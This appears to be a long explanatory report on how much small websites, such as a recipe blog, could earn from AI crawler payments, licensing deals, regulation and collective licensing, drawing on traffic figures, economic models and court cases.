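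At TollBit's average ratio of bots to people, the recipe site would get only about 3,200 bot visits a month. A few small sites have published their own counts, most of them higher. Newswire's *What AI bots did on a New Zealand news site* (2026) reports 12,396 requests from AI bots in 11 days, or about 33,800 a month. ai.rud.is' *Site Observatory* (2026), a log report that a software agent writes for a personal site, gives an average of 221 a day for one week in August. WebDecoy's *AI Crawler Report* (2026) covers a bot-detection company's website, and MissedTakes' *AI crawler traffic statistics* covers a site that grades the predictions of sports and political pundits. The table assumes that every request is a paid fetch.

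| Site | AI crawler requests in 30 days | Income at 0.1 cents each | Income at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai.rud.is | About 6,600 | $7 | $66 |
| WebDecoy | 29,322 | $29 | $293 |
| Newswire | About 33,800 | $34 | $338 |
| MissedTakes | 260,536 | $261 | $2,605 |

At the minimum price, none of the four would earn $600. The personal site would have to charge 9 cents per request to get there, and Newswire about 1.8 cents. (AI assistants also sent Newswire 194 human visitors in those 11 days. At 2 cents each, that comes to about $11 a month.)

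MissedTakes looks like the exception, because at 1 cent per request it would earn more than the recipe site ever did from advertising, provided crawlers kept visiting as often. OpenAI's search crawler made 113,423 of the requests to the site in one month, while Googlebot made 7,233. At that price, OpenAI would owe this one small site $1,134 a month, and would probably set its crawler to visit less often.

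These counts date from when crawlers read most pages for free. WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026) points out that setting a price effectively blocks any crawler that won't pay. Nobody has published what crawlers pay, so a site owner can't tell how many would keep reading the site if charged.

The price of the same text elsewhere also limits what she can charge. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) describes data brokers that crawl the web and sell the pages to AI developers. One of them, Exa, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, or a tenth of a cent each. An AI company that can buy a lentil soup recipe from Exa at that price has little reason to pay the site ten times as much. She could try to block Exa's crawler too, but Exa would still have soup recipes from other sites.

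Growth in bot traffic could change these sums. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, expects this to happen within five years. At the minimum price, the recipe site needs five paid fetches for each human page view to earn its $600. If Prince is right, it would be enough for one bot request in 200 to be a paid one. But his forecast covers all automated requests, most of which are free for whoever makes them. Each paid fetch costs an AI company money, so paid fetches will probably grow much more slowly. (Prince's company also sells the means of charging for them.)

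Google's contribution pilot wouldn't fill the $600 monthly gap either. A payment of a tenth of 1% of advertising revenue would come to $2 a month, and Google would have to pay 300 times that.

The best case from these figures comes surprisingly close. If the recipe site gets as many bot requests as Newswire, every bot pays 1 cent per request, and Google pays $250 a month, the upper limit of "less than $1,000" over four months, the site earns $588 a month. With TollBit's average traffic, the minimum price and Google's 0.1%, it earns $5.20. The lower figure is much more realistic for a recipe site, because the higher one requires every crawler to pay ten times Exa's price and Google to treat the site far better than it reportedly treats several others.

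### The price of an answer

Another way to set a fair payment is to start from what an AI answer costs publishers in lost clicks. At 2 cents a click, the fall from 15% to 8% in Pew's click rates means a loss per search of

(0.15 − 0.08) × 2 cents = 0.14 cents,

or about a seventh of a cent, which all the sources of the answer would have to share.

This assumes that the summary caused the whole gap, although Pew's study can't show that. It also counts at most one click per search and ignores the 1% of cases where people clicked a link inside the summary. Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids these problems and found a much larger loss of 0.23 clicks per search with an AI Overview. The value of a click also varies. Carrie Forrest's food blog earns up to about 3 cents per visit, and a site with few American readers might earn 1 cent or less.

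| Clicks lost per search | Cost if a click is worth 1 cent | Cost at 2 cents | Cost at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (Pew, allowing for clicks inside the summary) | 0.06 cents | 0.12 cents | 0.18 cents |
| 0.07 (Pew, ordinary results only) | 0.07 cents | 0.14 cents | 0.21 cents |
| 0.23 (Agarwal and Sen) | 0.23 cents | 0.46 cents | 0.69 cents |

A fair payment could range from about 0.06 to 0.67 cents per answer. If three sources split 0.14 cents equally, the recipe site would have to contribute to about 1.3 million answers a month to earn $600. If they split 0.46 cents, it would need about 390,000. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many answers a site of this size contributes to.

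Google could probably afford such payments. It earned about $198 billion from search in 2024 and reports more than five trillion searches a year, which comes to roughly 4 cents per search. At 2 cents per click, replacing the lost clicks would take between 3% and 12% of that. The share would be larger for a question about soup, because advertisers pay most to reach people who are about to buy something expensive.

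Even if the total payment matches the total loss, an equal split can underpay the sites that lost the most. When an Overview sits at the top of the page, the first ordinary result loses 0.11 clicks, worth 0.22 cents, and all sites together lose 0.28 clicks, worth 0.56 cents. If the answer draws on ten pages and they split the payment equally, the site with the first result receives about 0.06 cents, a quarter of its loss, while a site that ranked ninth and rarely got a click receives more than it lost.

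Payment per use also covers fewer events than payment per fetch. Pachal cites research by AirOps, which found that about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers. If the recipe site had 60,000 fetches a month, perhaps 9,000 would lead to a use, and the site would need 6.7 cents per use to earn $600. That is nearly 50 times the value of the clicks lost on one search, which was 0.14 cents. But a stored copy can be used in many answers, which would raise the number of uses and lower the price the site needs.

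### Deals worth millions

Direct deals involve much larger sums. Price puts the estimated value of the five-year agreement between OpenAI and News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, at $250 million. That is $50 million a year, about the combined income of 2,000 sites like the example. Amazon reportedly agreed to pay *The New York Times* about $20 million a year, and People Inc. receives at least $16 million a year from OpenAI. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency and large legal databases, has reported $33 million in AI licensing revenue. Most agreements are confidential, so the known ones may not be typical.

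These fees are fairly small for the companies that receive them. The New York Times Company took in about $2.6 billion in 2024, so Amazon's payment is less than 1% of its revenue. The same share of the recipe site's income would be about $15 a month. The newspaper keeps most of the fee as profit because it has already paid for the articles, but the fee wouldn't come close to supporting its newsroom. No deal on this scale shows that a publisher could live on AI payments alone.

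A direct deal can still pay the publisher a fixed fee with no intermediary's cut, which a small site can't get from a marketplace. In return, the AI company gets a large archive, a steady supply of new articles and probably some protection from a lawsuit. Brookings notes that the publishers with deals are also the ones most likely to be able to sue.

New deals seem to be getting rarer. According to Pachal, one publishing executive said at a London event in autumn 2026 that talks with AI companies had almost stopped. Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who tracks how newsrooms use AI, considers the market for deals with AI model makers effectively closed. These are only two people's impressions, but small publishers have little reason to hope that such deals will eventually reach them.

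### The three tiers of the market

The Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopolies, studied this market in *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* (2026). Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups. They sorted the market into three tiers:

| Tier | How publishers sell | Who takes part |
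|---|---|---|
| Direct deals | By contract with one AI company | National and international brands |
| Intermediaries | Through a marketplace or network such as TollBit, Cloudflare or Microsoft | Publishers that sign up or receive an invitation |
| Everyone else | They have no way to sell | Most publishers and creators |

Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* calls the bottom tier the "uncompensated majority", which includes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English, specialist outlets and individual creators. The top tier is much smaller. Price reports that OpenAI has agreements with about 35 publishers, while Perplexity's programme includes around 20 outlets and Microsoft's marketplace started with eight.

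The middle tier is growing, and a one-person site can now join parts of it. Pachal reports that more than 7,000 publisher sites had installed TollBit's technology by October 2026, and Google's pilot also pays some small blogs. The study describes small creators as absent from the market, which is now a little out of date. But joining a marketplace doesn't guarantee buyers, so a recipe blogger could move from the bottom tier to the middle in an afternoon and still earn only $3 a month.

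Radsch, who also wrote the Brookings commentary, adds that most start-ups in the middle tier depend on venture capital, so a large technology company could buy them. A publisher that joined TollBit to avoid dealing with the biggest AI companies could then find that one of them owned the marketplace. The institute wants legislation, and its interviews can't show how much a typical small site earns, but the list of known deals supports its main point about who gets the money.

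### Why small sites are weak sellers

A contract for a small payment takes about as long to read as one for a large payment. At $300 an hour, a thousand hours of a lawyer's time would cost News Corp less than 1% of one year's fee from OpenAI. One hour would cost the recipe site nearly eight years of the $3.20 a month it earns from fetches. Standard contracts solve part of this problem, but the site's owner still has to compare the schemes, fill in tax forms and check the reports.

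Minimum payouts can delay the small sums she earns, and splitting her income among several schemes makes the wait longer. If each scheme pays only once it owes her $100, she would wait just over a year for a payment from one scheme that earned her $8 a month, but more than four years if she earned $2 a month from each of four schemes. Public schemes can have revenue thresholds too. Australia's plan to make platforms pay for news excludes publishers with revenue below $150,000, though a grants programme covers the smallest, according to SODP Dispatch (2026). The recipe site would not qualify for the platform payments, because it takes in $24,000 a year and publishes no news.

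Forrest's biggest handicap is that an AI company can easily replace her pages. *One food blogger watched her traffic fall* (Lagidze, 2026) describes how Google's summaries began to answer the questions that her posts were written for, even "how to cut a banana". A model can answer that without looking anything up. If it does search, thousands of free pages on bananas would do as well as hers, so an AI company has almost no reason to pay her.

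Small publishers can't threaten to sue an AI company that takes their pages without paying as credibly as large publishers can. Sites can ask AI bots to stay out, but compliance is voluntary, and the Open Markets Institute reports that the rate at which bots bypass these restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months. A recipe site's threat to sue is even weaker because American copyright law doesn't protect a bare list of ingredients.

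Payments also tend to go to well-known sites. In the earlier tests of citations, ChatGPT's model was more likely to cite websites it could name from memory. But even a famous site can be useful without getting credit. Pachal cites a study in which the marketing-software company Ahrefs analyzed 1.4 million prompts and found that ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit to understand a topic but rarely cited it. Reddit is big enough to negotiate its own contracts, unlike a little-known blog that helps the model in the same way.

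### What small creators have to offer

Many small sites have information that nobody else has. A local reporter may be the only person who wrote down what the school board decided, and a hobbyist may know more about one make of sewing machine than anyone else online. Google's pilot paid more for niche subjects, which suggests that buyers value such knowledge.

Nicolas Bouliane has run All About Berlin, a guide for newcomers to the city, since 2017 and has lived on its income since 2020. Government offices refer people to it, and Berlin's immigration office uses his data about its own work. In *AI is killing All About Berlin*, Bouliane (2026) reports that the site has lost 75% of its traffic, which he blames on Google's AI Overviews. He has stopped writing new guides and is preparing to earn a living another way. His local knowledge didn't stop Google from summarising the site, and he mentions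 no income from AI companies.

AI companies might still pay well for rare knowledge if they had to buy it, but few people ask about rare things. If 300 people a month ask a question that only one site can answer, that site would need $2 per answer to earn $600 a month. A law firm might pay that for an answer about residence permits, but a chatbot company whose subscribers pay $20 a month can't afford it for many questions.

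A local newspaper has a better chance because more people need it. In a town of 20,000, suppose each resident asks one question a month that depends on the newspaper's reporting. At 3 cents an answer, the newspaper earns $600 a month. To pay one reporter $4,000 a month, it would need 20 cents an answer, which is over 40 times the higher estimate of what lost clicks are worth. To support a newsroom, even exclusive local news would need an unusually high price or many questions per resident.

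First-hand testing has a similar appeal. Suppose the recipe site's owner spends $150 on ingredients and freezer space to test how well 12 kinds of lentils keep over three months in the freezer. At 1 cent for every answer that uses her result, she would recover that money after 15,000 answers, before counting her time. Copyright protects her description of the test but not the result, so another site can repeat her finding in a sentence. She would do best with tests whose results soon go out of date, such as reviews of new kitchen gadgets, because buyers would need new results before rivals had finished copying the old ones.

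Joining a payment scheme could become almost effortless. Lohe promises Cloudflare's customers that they can charge for pages without building their own payment system. Blanco (2026), in *Cobrar a la IA por contenido*, describes a trial by Suganthan Mohanadasan, who writes for Search Engine Journal. Mohanadasan charged 1 cent for a page on his site, and on 15 September 2026 it received five automatic payments from AI agents. One came from Anthropic's Claude Code, running on his own computer and paying with test tokens that have no real value. The trial shows that an agent can pay a small site without a person's help, but it does not show that any AI company wants to pay.

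Small sites came to earn a living from advertising in much the same way, through automatic auctions. But many advertisers could bid for the same reader, and an advertiser that wanted to reach someone on the owner's page had to buy a slot there. Far fewer companies buy content for AI, and they can get their facts about lentils from a different page. Pachal reports that Cloudflare is working on a system that would alert publishers when a buyer wants their content and let them accept, decline or negotiate. That would save the owner from having to search for buyers, but it wouldn't strengthen her bargaining position.

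Small sites are also cheap to run. If hosting costs $50 a month, a hobbyist with a salary from another job could keep a site online with 5,000 paid fetches a month at 1 cent each. The crawler counts above suggest that a small site could get that many, if the crawlers' operators agree to pay. The same payments would probably do very little for someone who makes a living from her site, because her largest cost is her own time, which doesn't shrink with the size of the site.

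Some small sites are doing well without these payments. *The Great Blogging Collapse* (Stanica, 2026) followed 100 once-successful blogs over four years. The median blog lost 85% of its search traffic, but 21 grew. The median may overstate the decline, because Stanica brokers website sales and because a sample chosen for past success will usually include some blogs that were at their peak. Changes to Google's rankings also hurt many of the blogs. If the recipe site lost 85% of its visits, it would earn $300 a month from advertising and would need 1.7 million paid fetches at the minimum price to get back to $2,000. Learning what the 21 blogs did differently would help such a site far more than joining a payment scheme.

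Radsch argues more broadly that creators have bargaining power because AI systems need a continuous supply of good human writing. A company that destroys the income of the people who produce it therefore harms its own product. This is a strong argument for publishers acting together, but a single recipe blogger has no such power, because ChatGPT's answers about soup would be just as good without her. Each AI company also has a reason to let its competitors pay to keep her in business.

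The supply of free, up-to-date pages is already shrinking in places. Bouliane reports that many site owners have contacted him privately, and that some have put their work behind a paywall while others have left their sites online but stopped updating them. AI companies can keep using the neglected pages for free. Although answers about boiling lentils will stay correct for decades, those about German residence permits could be wrong as soon as the rules change.

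## Why do most AI companies not pay for most of the web?

AI companies have a selfish reason to keep publishers in business, because AI answers go out of date without new pages. Most publishers still receive nothing from these companies, partly because no single company gains enough from paying them.

### A model of a shrinking web

In *When Search Eats the Web*, Peyronnet (2026) treats the pages that crawlers can reach as a shared resource, like a fishery. Any AI company can draw on it, and nobody has to pay for its upkeep.

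The main variable is the extraction rate, *e*, the share of a page's value that an AI company keeps without sending a visit back. An ordinary search engine has a rate of 0. At a rate of 1, readers get everything from the answer and publishers get no visits. A higher rate harms the open web in three ways.

The first is that some publishers block crawlers and live on subscriptions or licences instead. A publisher whose work has quality θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays open as long as

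r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ.

The left side is a site's income from its remaining visits. The right side is what it would earn after closing, minus a fixed cost κ, which is the same for every site. Peyronnet's numerical example uses r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.3. In dollars, suppose the best site earned $2,000 a month from visits before AI answers. After closing, it would earn $1,200 minus $600 in costs. It therefore closes once AI answers take more than 70% of its visits. A site half as good would earn $600 minus the same $600 in costs, which leaves nothing, so it never closes. The best sites close first, and the average quality of the sites still open falls, which Peyronnet calls dilution.

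Publishers that stay open earn less, so they produce less (depletion). They also switch to material that goes out of date quickly, such as live data, because AI companies get the most value from pages that last (decay).

Publishers add new content at a rate n(e), and old content loses its value at a rate λ(e), where e is the extraction rate. While n is greater than λ, the amount of useful content settles at K(1 − λ/n), where K is the most the web could hold. Once λ reaches n, useful content declines to zero. In the example, λ reaches n when e is about 0.74.

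A single AI company that planned for the long run would stop well short of that point, because going that far would ruin its own supply. When several companies compete, each keeps what it gains by extracting more but bears only part of the damage. The extraction rates in this table are Peyronnet's, and the other two columns follow from the model's formulas.

| Competing AI companies | Extraction rate | Useful content left, compared with no extraction | Total value to the companies, compared with a single company |
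|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 68% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 56% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 39% | 74% |
| 50 | 0.72 | 15% | 27% |

All these companies care about the future. If they cared only about today's answers, seven would be enough in this example to push the rate to 1 and destroy the open web.

AI companies can't rely on users to warn them when they extract too much from the web. Whatever state the web is in, users prefer more direct answers, so extracting more always seems to satisfy them better. In the long run, though, users do best when the rate of extraction is no higher than a single far-sighted company would choose.

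Peyronnet chose the numbers so that all three kinds of damage would appear, so they are not estimates of the real web. The results on competition also depend on an assumption about how quickly the damage grows. The model assumes that new content depends on money from visits, which doesn't fit people who write because they want readers. Peyronnet also mentions a model by Gans in which AI takes over the easy tasks and the overall quality of people's contributions can rise.

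About 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million, according to research that Peyronnet cites. This is some evidence of dilution, but popular sites also have more staff to change the settings, which may explain part of the difference.

Peyronnet proposes seven remedies and groups them by who would have to agree to them, without ranking them by effect:

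| Who has to act | Remedies |
|---|---|
| An AI company alone | Promise sources a minimum number of visits; leave the full details behind the link |
| AI companies and publishers, by contract | Pay for each crawl; pay for new work instead of archives; pay by contribution to each answer |
| Publishers together, or a regulator | Bargain collectively; give legal force to a machine-readable statement of a site's terms |

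The remedies in the first row could start immediately. The payments in the second row can keep good publishers open and fund new work, but Peyronnet doesn't expect them to solve the competition problem, because each company could still extract value that its competitors had paid to preserve.

### Letting a competitor pay

Suppose five AI companies use the same group of recipe blogs, which need $1 million a year to keep going. The blogs are worth $300,000 a year to each company, or $1.5 million in total, so the companies as a group would gain by funding them. But a company that paid the whole bill would lose $700,000 a year, while its four competitors would each gain $300,000 without paying.

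If the five companies split the bill, each would pay $200,000 and come out $100,000 ahead. But each would do better by dropping out while the others kept paying, which economists call free-riding. The company that left would gain $300,000, and the other four would gain $50,000 each.

AI companies can't free-ride if only those that pay can get the pages. A newspaper with a paywall and lawyers can come close to restricting access this way, which helps explain why the large deals have gone to such publishers. An AI company that signs one of these deals gets pages its competitors may not be able to use.

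A recipe blogger wouldn't get much from exclusivity even if she could enforce it. Peyronnet points out that one publisher adds so little to the whole web that its threat to leave is weak. Google similarly warns site owners in the help pages for its AI opt-out that material from other sites may still appear and may resemble the excluded site's, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

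Sites have more power as a group, at least in specialised fields. Peyronnet cites a study by Fan and colleagues in which models were trained without pages from sites that had opted out. The models kept their general knowledge but did worse in specialised fields when major publishers' pages were missing.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

The oldest way to refuse a crawler is robots.txt, a plain text file that a site keeps at a standard address, such as example.com/robots.txt. A crawler that follows the convention reads this file before it fetches anything else. To keep out GPTBot, which collects training material for OpenAI, the owner of the recipe site needs only two lines, one naming the crawler and one listing the pages it should not fetch.

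A crawler that ignores the file still receives the page from the server. A list of names also misses any crawler that the owner hasn't heard of. She could disallow every crawler except the ones she names, but that might keep out a useful new search engine.

According to figures from the Open Markets Institute, a small but growing share of AI bots ignore these requests. The true share could be higher, because any such count misses bots that pass for human readers.

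A network provider such as Cloudflare can refuse to deliver a page to a crawler. The digital signatures used in Pay Per Crawl let the provider recognise crawlers that identify themselves, but a crawler disguised as someone's web browser won't sign its requests. The provider then has to judge by behaviour, such as how quickly the visitor moves through the site. If it judges too strictly, it will also block some people.

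Cloudflare had already begun to block AI crawlers by default in mid-2025, as Brookings describes. In July 2026 it announced new defaults that depend on what a crawler does. From 15 September, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*:

- Search engines can still index every page.
- Crawlers that collect training material, and AI agents, can't open pages that carry advertisements.
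- A crawler that combines search with those other tasks can't open such pages either, unless it lets the site's owner separate the uses.

The new defaults apply to new customers, new sites of existing customers, and everyone on the free plan who hasn't changed the settings. Owners can let the bots back in at any time. If the example recipe site used the free plan, it would have begun refusing training crawlers without its owner doing anything. Many owners of small sites will never change the setting, so the default is effectively their policy. The default also covers a lot of traffic. Rijo reports that, by Cloudflare's count, programs made 57.4% of requests for web pages in mid-2026.

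A publisher that blocks AI crawlers can't take back the copies AI companies already have. Those companies can also get copies from data brokers and archives, or find the same facts on other sites. Blocking can also reduce visits. According to the study of news publishers' strategies that Peyronnet cites, large publishers that blocked AI crawlers got less traffic than they could have expected without blocking. A recipe site that gets almost no visitors from chatbots probably risks far less by blocking OpenAI than by blocking Google.

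### One crawler for search and AI answers

Googlebot collects pages for both Google's ordinary results and its AI answers. Blocking Googlebot would eventually cost a site that depends on search most of its income. For a long time, an owner who wanted to stay in search but out of AI Overviews had only imprecise tools. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* explains that its older limits on previews applied to Overviews but also made the site's ordinary results less informative.

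On 3 June 2026 Google began testing a separate opt-out in Search Console. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered it to offer one on the same day. Something Inc. reports that the worldwide rollout finished on 31 August. The new setting is one of three that an owner may need:

| Setting | What it keeps the site out of | What it doesn't affect |
|---|---|---|
| Search generative AI | AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover | Training, the Gemini app and ordinary search |
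| Google-Extended, a name used in robots.txt | Training of future Gemini models, and retrieval in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's service for developers | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Noindex | Google Search altogether | Nothing in search remains |

Google says the first setting doesn't affect a site's ordinary ranking. Every site is included by default, and owners can't yet exclude individual pages. A specialist quoted by Search Engine Journal expects sites that opt out to also disappear from Top Stories, Google's box of news links, when it appears inside an AI Overview. Google hasn't confirmed this.

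The bigger problem is that opting out doesn't remove the Overview. Suppose the recipe site is the first ordinary result for "can I freeze lentil soup". Agarwal and Sen found that an Overview above a result like this roughly halves its clicks. If the owner opts out, Google can write the Overview from other sites, so her result still loses those clicks, and she also gives up any clicks from links inside the Overview. She would get the lost clicks back only if so many sites opted out that Google had nothing good to write from, or if her page had something no other site could supply.

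In July 2026 the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use Google's AI opt-out and what would persuade them to. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, describes both of their options as unattractive. They can contribute to summaries that replace visits to their sites, or give up a place in the part of the page that people see first.

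### The British order and the cases against Google

The British order goes further than Google's new setting. CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers anyone who puts content on the web, including food bloggers as well as newspapers. Most of it took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has to let publishers withhold their pages from both training and retrieval, in search and in products such as Gemini. It must credit sources clearly in its AI answers and give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content there. The first version of Google's report showed how often a site appeared but not how many clicks it got, according to Something Inc. Google may not rank a site lower for opting out.

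By 3 March 2027, Google must also let owners exclude individual pages and directories. The recipe site could then withhold its three-month freezer test while leaving its ordinary recipes in AI answers.

The order covers only what Google shows to users in Britain, and it doesn't require Google to remove pages that are already in its models. Google can't pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it can use open datasets that contain the same pages.

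Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, as OpenAI and Microsoft do. They argued that they could then see in their own logs why Google was fetching a page, and wouldn't have to trust it to respect a setting. The CMA accepted that separate crawlers could work about as well as the new controls, but chose the controls because it expected them to cost much less. Googlebot accounts for about half of all web crawling, and even a small extra cost per site would add up if Google crawled the whole web twice. Someone would also still have to check what Google did with the pages it fetched.

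The order doesn't require Google to pay anyone. The CMA hopes a real option to refuse will help publishers negotiate, and says it will bring forward further measures if needed to secure "a fair exchange of value". Several publishers told the CMA they couldn't realistically refuse, because Overviews are so prominent.

The European Commission opened its own investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025, which could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue. Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, and in October five French trade groups filed a complaint to add French evidence, as Rijo reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026). The groups have published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures, so its strength is hard to judge. In August, a French press association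 separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, as Stanciuc reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026).

The Commission fined Google €460 million in July 2026 over how it treats its own services in search, but the decision did not cover AI Overviews, according to Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026).

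American publishers have had less success with competition law. On 30 September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed lawsuits by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, and the homework-help company Chegg. Both had argued that Google used its power in search to get content for AI without paying. Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, but he wrote that these claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, 2026). *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) reports that he recognised the harm to publishers but found that federal competition law didn't cover it.

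### Facts, wording and copies

Copyright protects the way someone expresses a fact but not the fact itself. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), when it allowed one publisher to copy names and telephone numbers from another's directory. A chatbot may therefore tell a cook that red lentils go mushy in the freezer, even if only one site has tested this.

An AI company also copies pages before it writes the answer, first to train a model and again when it retrieves them for a question. In the United States, copying without permission can be legal as "fair use". Judges consider, among other things, what the copy is for and whether it harms the market for the original.

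The best-known rulings on training came in 2025, from trial judges who disagreed on important points:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool. The judge decided that this was not fair use.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.
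- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had brought too little evidence that its models hurt their sales.

None of these rulings settles the law on retrieval. The authors who sued Anthropic didn't claim that its chatbot's answers copied their books. A retrieval system reads the current version of a page while the user waits, and its answer can immediately replace a visit, which makes harm to the market easier to show. But a two-sentence answer that takes only facts may copy nothing the law protects, which leaves the publisher to argue about the copy the system made to read the page.

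In November 2025, a New York judge allowed several publishers to go ahead with a claim against the AI company Cohere over its summaries of their articles. The judge found that some of the summaries may have followed the originals too closely, but did not decide who was right.

A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. European news publishers also have a separate right, created in 2019, over online uses of their publications. The right doesn't cover facts, links or very short extracts, and it protects only the press, so it doesn't help a recipe blog.

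The leading case on retrieval is *Like Company v Google Ireland*, which began when Google's chatbot summarised a Hungarian publisher's article. Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union heard Like Company's submissions* reports that by the hearing in March 2026, the publisher's accusations also covered AI Overviews and AI Mode. On 3 November 2026, an Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, found that a chatbot may infringe the press right when it retrieves and reuses articles in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

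The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, accept that the publisher's complaint is plausible but urge the court to be careful because its answer could affect far more than one chatbot. In a case brought by Meta, the same court ruled in May 2026 that Italy's system for settling payments to press publishers may be compatible with EU law, as Rosati (2026) explains in *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law*.

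This uncertainty gives AI companies little reason to sign a ten-year contract today, because a court might decide next year that they can retrieve pages without paying. Signing could also weaken their defence, because publishers can cite the contracts as proof that a market for licences exists and that unpaid use harms it. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases rejected that argument for training, but publishers may have a better chance with retrieval now that several marketplaces sell it.

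### The AI companies' case

Google argues that publishers already get something in return. It says that AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion, and that it has added more links and website previews to the answers. People also now ask longer and more unusual questions, which could bring readers to sites they would never have found. Publishers reply that exposure doesn't pay their hosting bills. Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports them, because it found fewer clicks overall even though the Overviews contained links.

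A second argument is cost. An AI company has to pay for computing every time it writes an answer, and many chatbot users pay it nothing. If a company wrote a billion answers a day and paid publishers 0.46 cents for each, the value of the clicks lost in that experiment at 2 cents a click, it would owe them about $1.7 billion a year. Google could probably afford that, but a start-up paying the same amount per answer might not survive. Publishers can reply that AI companies also have large bills for chips and electricity, and nobody expects those to be free.

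The companies' best legal argument, that everyone is free to use facts, is also a reasonable moral one. Publishers rely on the same freedom. Newspapers rewrite each other's stories, and the owner of the recipe site presumably learned from other people's recipes. If she had to pay for each fact she picked up, she couldn't write at all. But a cook who reads ten recipes and writes an eleventh doesn't take most of the readers away from the first ten, while an AI answer can do that to thousands of sites at once. Somebody also has to do the original reporting, such as sitting through a council meeting, before there are any facts to use.

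Brookings adds that lost visits are too narrow a measure of what publishers contribute, since the models also learned from their work.

Google has accused publishers of free-riding too. It told the CMA that if publishers could separate retrieval from training outside search, some would allow retrieval to keep their traffic but refuse the training that makes AI products possible. It also complained that British transparency rules could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The second complaint has some merit, since the order doesn't apply to OpenAI or Perplexity, but neither company controls the search engine that most websites depend on.

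Some publishers told the CMA that they had agreed to let Google crawl their pages only so that it could list and link to them. They want Google to ask before it uses a page in an AI answer. Google's setting instead includes pages unless the publisher opts out, so a blogger who has never heard of the setting is included.

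## Could collective licences or laws reach small publishers?

Ten thousand publishers selling their work together would be harder for an AI company to ignore than one recipe site. Songwriters have sold their work this way for more than a century. A buyer pays one organisation for a licence to use many people's songs, and the organisation shares the money with the songwriters. If AI companies won't buy such a licence for web pages, governments could make them negotiate, or set a price by law.

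### How a bar pays for its music

A bar may play songs by a hundred writers in one evening. The owner couldn't negotiate with each of them, and a songwriter couldn't collect from every bar. Most American songwriters therefore join ASCAP or BMI, which license their songs for public performance. The bar pays a yearly fee for a blanket licence, which covers every song in the organisation's collection.

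A bar with a blanket music licence pays the same fee however many songs it plays, so the owner saves nothing by playing fewer. An AI company with a blanket licence would likewise save nothing by leaving a source out of an answer, whereas it could save money that way if it paid per citation.

The organisation then has to work out whose songs people heard. Streaming services can report every play, but for some broadcasters the organisation relies on samples. Nobody writes down what a bar plays, so the organisation uses radio logs and similar data as a guide, and a writer whose songs are popular only in bars may get nothing. Suppose 1,000 bars pay $500 each, and the organisation keeps 10% of the $500,000 for its costs. If one writer's songs make up one in every 10,000 plays in the data, she gets $45.

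News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025), a guide from an American publishers' trade group, says collective licensing organisations charge fees of 5 to 30%, with American ones usually lower. It adds that these organisations often have a duty not to discriminate among their members, which gives small members some protection.

ASCAP and BMI control so many songs that a radio station can hardly do without them. Under old settlements with the US government, they have to license anyone who asks. If they can't agree on a fee with a station, a federal judge sets it, and the little-known songwriters they represent benefit without going to court themselves.

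### Songs and soup recipes

Like songwriters, web publishers number in the millions and have only a few large buyers, and most would spend more on negotiating than their work would earn. The RSL Collective's *Collective Representation for the Internet* names the songwriters' collectives ASCAP and BMI as models for Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a project to sell collective licences for the web.

A music collective can put pressure on radio stations by threatening to withdraw its songs, because listeners want particular songs and a station without the hits loses its audience. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for one particular lentil soup recipe, so a collective of recipe sites would need most of the good sites as members before a threat to withdraw had much force. News publishers in a small language are in a stronger position, because few other pages cover the same events.

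Uses of web pages are also harder to count than plays of a song. Software can recognise a recording because it sounds the same wherever it is played, whereas an AI answer combines material from several pages and rewords it. Doug Leeds, who co-founded RSL, told Guaglione that "a song is a song is a song" but that web content varies so much that his group had to write its own rules for dividing the money.

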